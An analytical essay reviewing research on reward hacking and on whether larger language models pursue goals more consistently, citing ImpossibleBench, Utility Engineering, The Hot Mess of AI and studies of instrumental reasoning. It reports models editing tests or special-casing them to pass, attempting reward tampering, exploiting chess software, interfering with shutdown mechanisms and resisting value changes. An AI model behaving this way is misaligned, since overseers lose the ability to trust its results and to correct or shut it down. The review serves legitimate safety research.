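*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language models break their instructions to pass tests. The researchers took programming tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. On one set of tasks, in which they had changed a single expected result per task, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tests as special cases.

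Cheating almost disappeared when the researchers hid the tests from the model. Stricter instructions also reduced it, though by very different amounts in different settings. The actions available to the model therefore mattered a great deal, as they did in the experiment where language models exploited the software running a chess game. A model might plausibly take a small change to an expected result as a correction to the instructions, but this explanation is much less plausible when the model rewrites the test itself.

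A more extreme form of reward hacking is *reward tampering*, in which a system gains control of the mechanism that issues its rewards. Bengio and colleagues report that a leading developer had already seen one model try this and fail. They add that, where tampering is possible, the strategy that earns the most reward is to take control of the rewards and then keep running to collect them. A real model may never find this strategy.

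*ImpossibleBench* tested finished models and did not vary their training, so it does not prove that outcome training caused the behaviour. Byrnes gives a reason to suspect that it did. Training on human feedback selects for behaviour that people like, while outcome training selects for success by any means the checker fails to catch. He says that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by lying and cheating, which would have strengthened those habits. He also cites reports from experienced users that the newer reasoning models cheat more often than earlier models. Byrnes thinks developers will fix such bugs, but he doubts that they can entirely remove the pressure to cheat.

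### Are these systems still bounded by their tasks?

One could read this evidence as showing that the means a model uses are open-ended, but that it optimises only for the task it is given. A model that rewrites a test is optimising to pass it and has no evident plan beyond that, which makes it very different from a machine whose goal is to reshape the world.

Ordinary use of language models also supports this reading. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 discussion, one participant considered the old example of a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. He expected a robot controlled by a language model to fill the cauldron sensibly and stop when asked, much as ChatGPT usually avoided absurdly literal readings of requests. Another participant attributed this to prediction training, saying that it teaches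 a model what people normally mean. On Byrnes's account, heavier outcome training could erode that good sense.

But the task is a weak boundary if it limits only the system's goal. The definition of open-ended optimisation also covers the means used and the part of the world affected, and a model that edits the tests has already gone beyond the means its designers intended. How far the effects spread then depends on what else the model can access. A bounded task can also give a system reasons to do things useful for many other tasks, such as finding out how its work will be scored or gaining access to more computers.

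The evidence also doesn't show whether outcome training teaches a model to do whatever completes the task it has been given, or a more general tendency to find the scorer and raise the score. The two would look the same in a single evaluation. An experimenter could separate them by telling a model that a task no longer counts towards any score, or that it has already received full marks. A model that has learned to complete the task should carry on in the first case, while one that has learned only to raise the score should make less effort in both.

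Time limits still restrict how far ahead a system has reason to plan. As in Drexler's translation example, a system gains nothing from plans whose benefits come after its task has ended, and most outcome training still ends each attempt within hours. This protection weakens as developers assign longer tasks. An agent with 20 minutes to fix a bug has little to gain from studying the scorer for an hour, but an agent with a week has time to do so.

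## Whether larger models pursue goals more consistently

An agent that spends part of its week studying the scorer wastes that work unless it keeps the same aim for the rest of the week. If general methods lead by themselves to strong optimisers, models should become more consistent in this way as developers make them larger and train them longer. Several groups have tried to measure this consistency, and their results conflict.

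### Grace's pseudo-agents

A perfectly consistent system would be a *utility maximiser*, always taking the action it expected to score best on one fixed utility function. Such a system would often have reason to control anything that could affect its goal, so the worry about powerful optimisers is strongest if future AI resembles a utility maximiser. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the term *pseudo-agent* for a machine that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser. Finding the best action every time would take more computation than any physical machine can do, so in her view all real systems, including people, are pseudo-agents.

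Pseudo-agents can differ enormously in how far they go to achieve a goal. A thermostat switches the heating on and off, and a better one might also open the windows. A much more goal-directed machine would seize any good opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, even if that meant paying for research or building a mining empire. Grace thinks many useful systems could be far less goal-directed than this. She imagines a machine that follows a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it, and nothing in its design would push it to become more consistent.

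The bitter lesson would count against building the machine if people had to write all those rules, but a network can also learn reflexes from data. Grace guessed in 2022 that the machine learning of the time produced something closer to her tidying machine than to a maximiser, though she noted that the concern is about later systems. So replacing hand-written rules with learning doesn't settle how consistently a system will pursue a goal.

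### Stated preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a language model's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked models which of two they would prefer. They usually put each question ten times, and they varied the order of the options. Then they looked for scores that would account for the answers. Each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², and the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

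P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the fall in poverty averages 1, the kayak averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty 84 per cent of the time.

The main text describes 18 open models and five proprietary ones, although the appendix lists 28 open ones. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The formula predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss decided each pair. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named their own highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the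 time.

More capable models also gave higher scores to situations that were likely to lead to outcomes they preferred. Suppose one situation leads to a good result 70 per cent of the time and another only 20 per cent. A model that scores situations only by their results should score the first higher, by an amount that fits those chances. Larger models came closer to this pattern across 20 such scenarios, but not when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

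This is the best evidence here that scale alone makes models more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same link between capability and consistency when models chose between real tasks instead of stating preferences about the world.

A consistent ranking can still be harmless. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, although they were also less willing to have their values changed. The researchers also altered a small model's ranking with a little further training on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

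### How stable the preferences are

Models sometimes answer "A" whichever outcome is in that position. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as an expression of indifference and average over the two orders. Averaging makes the formula predict better, which supports their reading. But it also turns one common kind of unstable answer into a tie, so it can't appear as a contradiction.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected that researchers can fit scores to almost any fixed set of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of statements from the earlier study, making a seven-step ladder for each. A model that prefers one statement to another should not become less likely to choose it when the statement offers more of what made it attractive. They compared each of 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements,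 which gave 3,000 sequences per model, and counted those in which the model's preference never fell from one step to the next.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, so consistency did not rise steadily with size. Letting a model reason before answering helped every time. The test is strict, since one small dip makes a whole sequence fail, and the researchers relied on other language models to write the ladders and check their order. So a low score doesn't mean that a model's preferences are close to random, but it does show that a model can fit one ranking well on the original statements and still make many choices that conflict with that ranking when the statements change.

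*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used another demanding test. Suppose a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If its answers came from one ranking plus ordinary random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. A model that did so only 60 per cent of the time would fail the test, even though its majority choices would contain no cycle. Every combination of model and dataset in the paper broke this rule significantly more often than a single ranking with noise would. A model can therefore switch between several rankings and still rarely produce cycles.

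Preferences make a system goal-directed only if they also guide its actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites a similar attempt by Zhou and Ackerman, who found no reliable effect when they tried to use models' preferences to get better work from them. A person who wanted a prize would normally try harder to win it. If a model puts no more effort into getting outcomes it ranks higher, its ranking is weak evidence of what it would pursue.

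### Effort on an assigned goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort directly. They defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and scored it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading is slightly wrong. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, the model averages 16.5 cm, and it would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it can. The model gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. To estimate the 17 cm, the researchers gave the model a separate task of only measuring a block, then simulated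 how well it would choose with errors of that size. A model that measures badly can therefore still score 1 if it performs as well as its measuring ability allows.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others involving blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though both seemed to fall a little short when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

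Greater ability also did not always come with greater effort. GPT-4o could carry out a building plan almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to make the plan. This counts against assuming that a more capable model will pursue its goal more fully.

The study doesn't show how effort changes with scale, because it didn't compare models that differed only in size. It also used one simple environment and models from early 2025, and it excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, in which case a model that stopped measuring early could have been pursuing another objective.

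### Systematic and random errors

A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to separate two kinds of failure:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the systematic part of the error, the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is the random part, how far individual answers scatter around the average. The researchers call variance divided by total error *error-incoherence*.

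Suppose a model picks one of two possible answers to a question on each attempt. Under the squared-error version of the formula, a correct answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, because it is off by 1 on each option.

| Correct answers | Systematic part | Random part | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

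The models in the top and bottom rows have the same amount of random error. It makes up a much larger share of the total error in the bottom row only because that model has almost no systematic error. A high random share therefore doesn't mean that a model behaves erratically overall.

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On questions where models reasoned for longer, more of the error was random. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Randomness made up a much larger share of the error in attempts with longer reasoning than in shorter ones. The two groups were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain this difference, though it could explain the one in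 the table.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy general knowledge questions, a smaller share of the error was random in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest ones, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the share did not rise for Llama 3 models on the hardest general knowledge questions.

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks finished closer to that point. Systematic error fell faster with size than random error did, so random error made up a larger share of the total. The researchers take this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the larger networks were also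 better optimisers in absolute terms, which matters more for the second claim than the share of their error that was random.

"The Hot Mess of AI" argues that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Its evidence supports this for long, difficult tasks in which the score matches what the developers want. The paper concedes that a badly chosen training objective would be different, because other errors would shrink as models improved while the error in the objective remained. Reward hacking is an example of this, and the paper's experiments weren't designed to test it.

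### Instrumental goals during training

If training on outcomes makes models stronger optimisers, they might more often adopt *instrumental goals*, such as the self-preservation and resource-gathering that Bostrom expected from agents with a wide range of aims. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with other models, but other differences between the models can be mistaken for effects of the training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training. They used 76 tasks about behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted actions. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning.

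| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Outcome training, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Outcome training, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The paper's abstract and body give different p-values for the fall from the first stage to the last, but all are below 0.05. A 32-billion-parameter version showed a similar fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. These results count against the idea that more outcome training steadily increases instrumental reasoning.

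The exact rates are less certain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69 per cent of responses on average and only 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some of the reasoning. Having more resources or staying in operation longer would have helped little with the outcome-training tasks, such as mathematics problems.

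A model that writes something less often might not be less likely to act on it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with other goals may also find it useful to behave well. Nothing in Alparslan and colleagues' results suggests that this happened in their model, but their test couldn't rule it out.

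By contrast, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased their stated preference for avoiding shutdown. This fits the rise that Alparslan and colleagues saw after training on preferred answers, before outcome training began.

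The same paper describes a 2026 experiment in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Such actions can be hard to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an objection by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that apparent instrumental goals may result from conflicting instructions. A model told to finish its work and also to allow a shutdown may have to disobey one instruction, whether or not it has any interest in continuing to run.

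### Why the results conflict

The findings differ partly because the researchers interpret the same behaviour differently. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, its answer switched between A and B on almost every attempt, which they present as an extreme case of incoherence. If the answers were evenly split, Mazeika and colleagues' formula would give the two options equal scores. That would count as indifference, and an indifferent model can be perfectly consistent.

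Reasoning also seems to make models more consistent in Ajayi and colleagues' work and less consistent in Hägele and colleagues'. But turning reasoning on is different from a model happening to reason for a long time. When Hägele and colleagues allowed more reasoning, the share of error that was random fell slightly for most models. Unusually long reasoning on a particular attempt may be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

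The measures would therefore bear on the second claim in different ways:

| Measure | Result that would support the claim | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to one ranking | Larger models act on the same ranking in new situations, even when nobody asks them to | The ranking fails to predict actions, or changes when the options change slightly |
| Use of abilities | Scores rise with size and stay high on long tasks | Scores stay level as abilities improve |
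| Split of errors | Random error falls on long tasks, and the remaining errors lead to the same unintended result | Random error keeps building up over long tasks, even in the largest models |
| Instrumental reasoning | It increases with training, and models act on it when they can | It decreases, along with the actions it would recommend |

Only the first row has much evidence of an increase with scale, and most of that evidence is about what models choose when asked. Even strong results in every row would not show how broad a system's goal was. AlphaZero's goal, for example, concerned only the game on the board.

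### Pressure to become more consistent

One reply to Grace is that competition and training will push pseudo-agents towards maximising. The argument from training has become stronger since she wrote. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance at each step of losing track of its aim and can't recover. It will complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Training on the outcomes of long tasks rewards the attempts that stay on course, and buyers will prefer agents that do. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces random error, and they expect other ways of correcting mistakes to help too, although an agent often can't undo its actions in the outside world.

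Another argument is that inconsistent systems have a reason to change themselves. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. Grace accepts that this creates some pressure towards consistency, but doubts that the pressure always makes a system consistent. A system that notices a conflict in how it values oranges and pears might decide to value them equally and still have a cycle elsewhere in its preferences.

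Grace replies to the argument from competition that buyers want systems that achieve a goal without harmful side effects. If maximisers are hard to control, buyers have a reason to choose systems that are much less agentic, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She concedes that the market may still favour more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the buyers. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers already have many incentives to make models more goal-directed.

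Like the economic half of Gwern's argument, these pressures give more reason to expect systems that reliably finish a job than systems that use every possible means. Grace imagines an AI that makes strategic plans to increase Walmart's profits but never tries to manipulate everybody's brains, because it has learned to behave like someone running a company. The language models that rewrote tests or exploited chess software fit this picture less well, because they used methods their designers hadn't intended. They may have been searching for any way to get the result, or repeating tricks that had earned rewards in training. An experimenter could help distinguish these explanations by blocking the familiar tricks and leaving open a method the model had never encountered.
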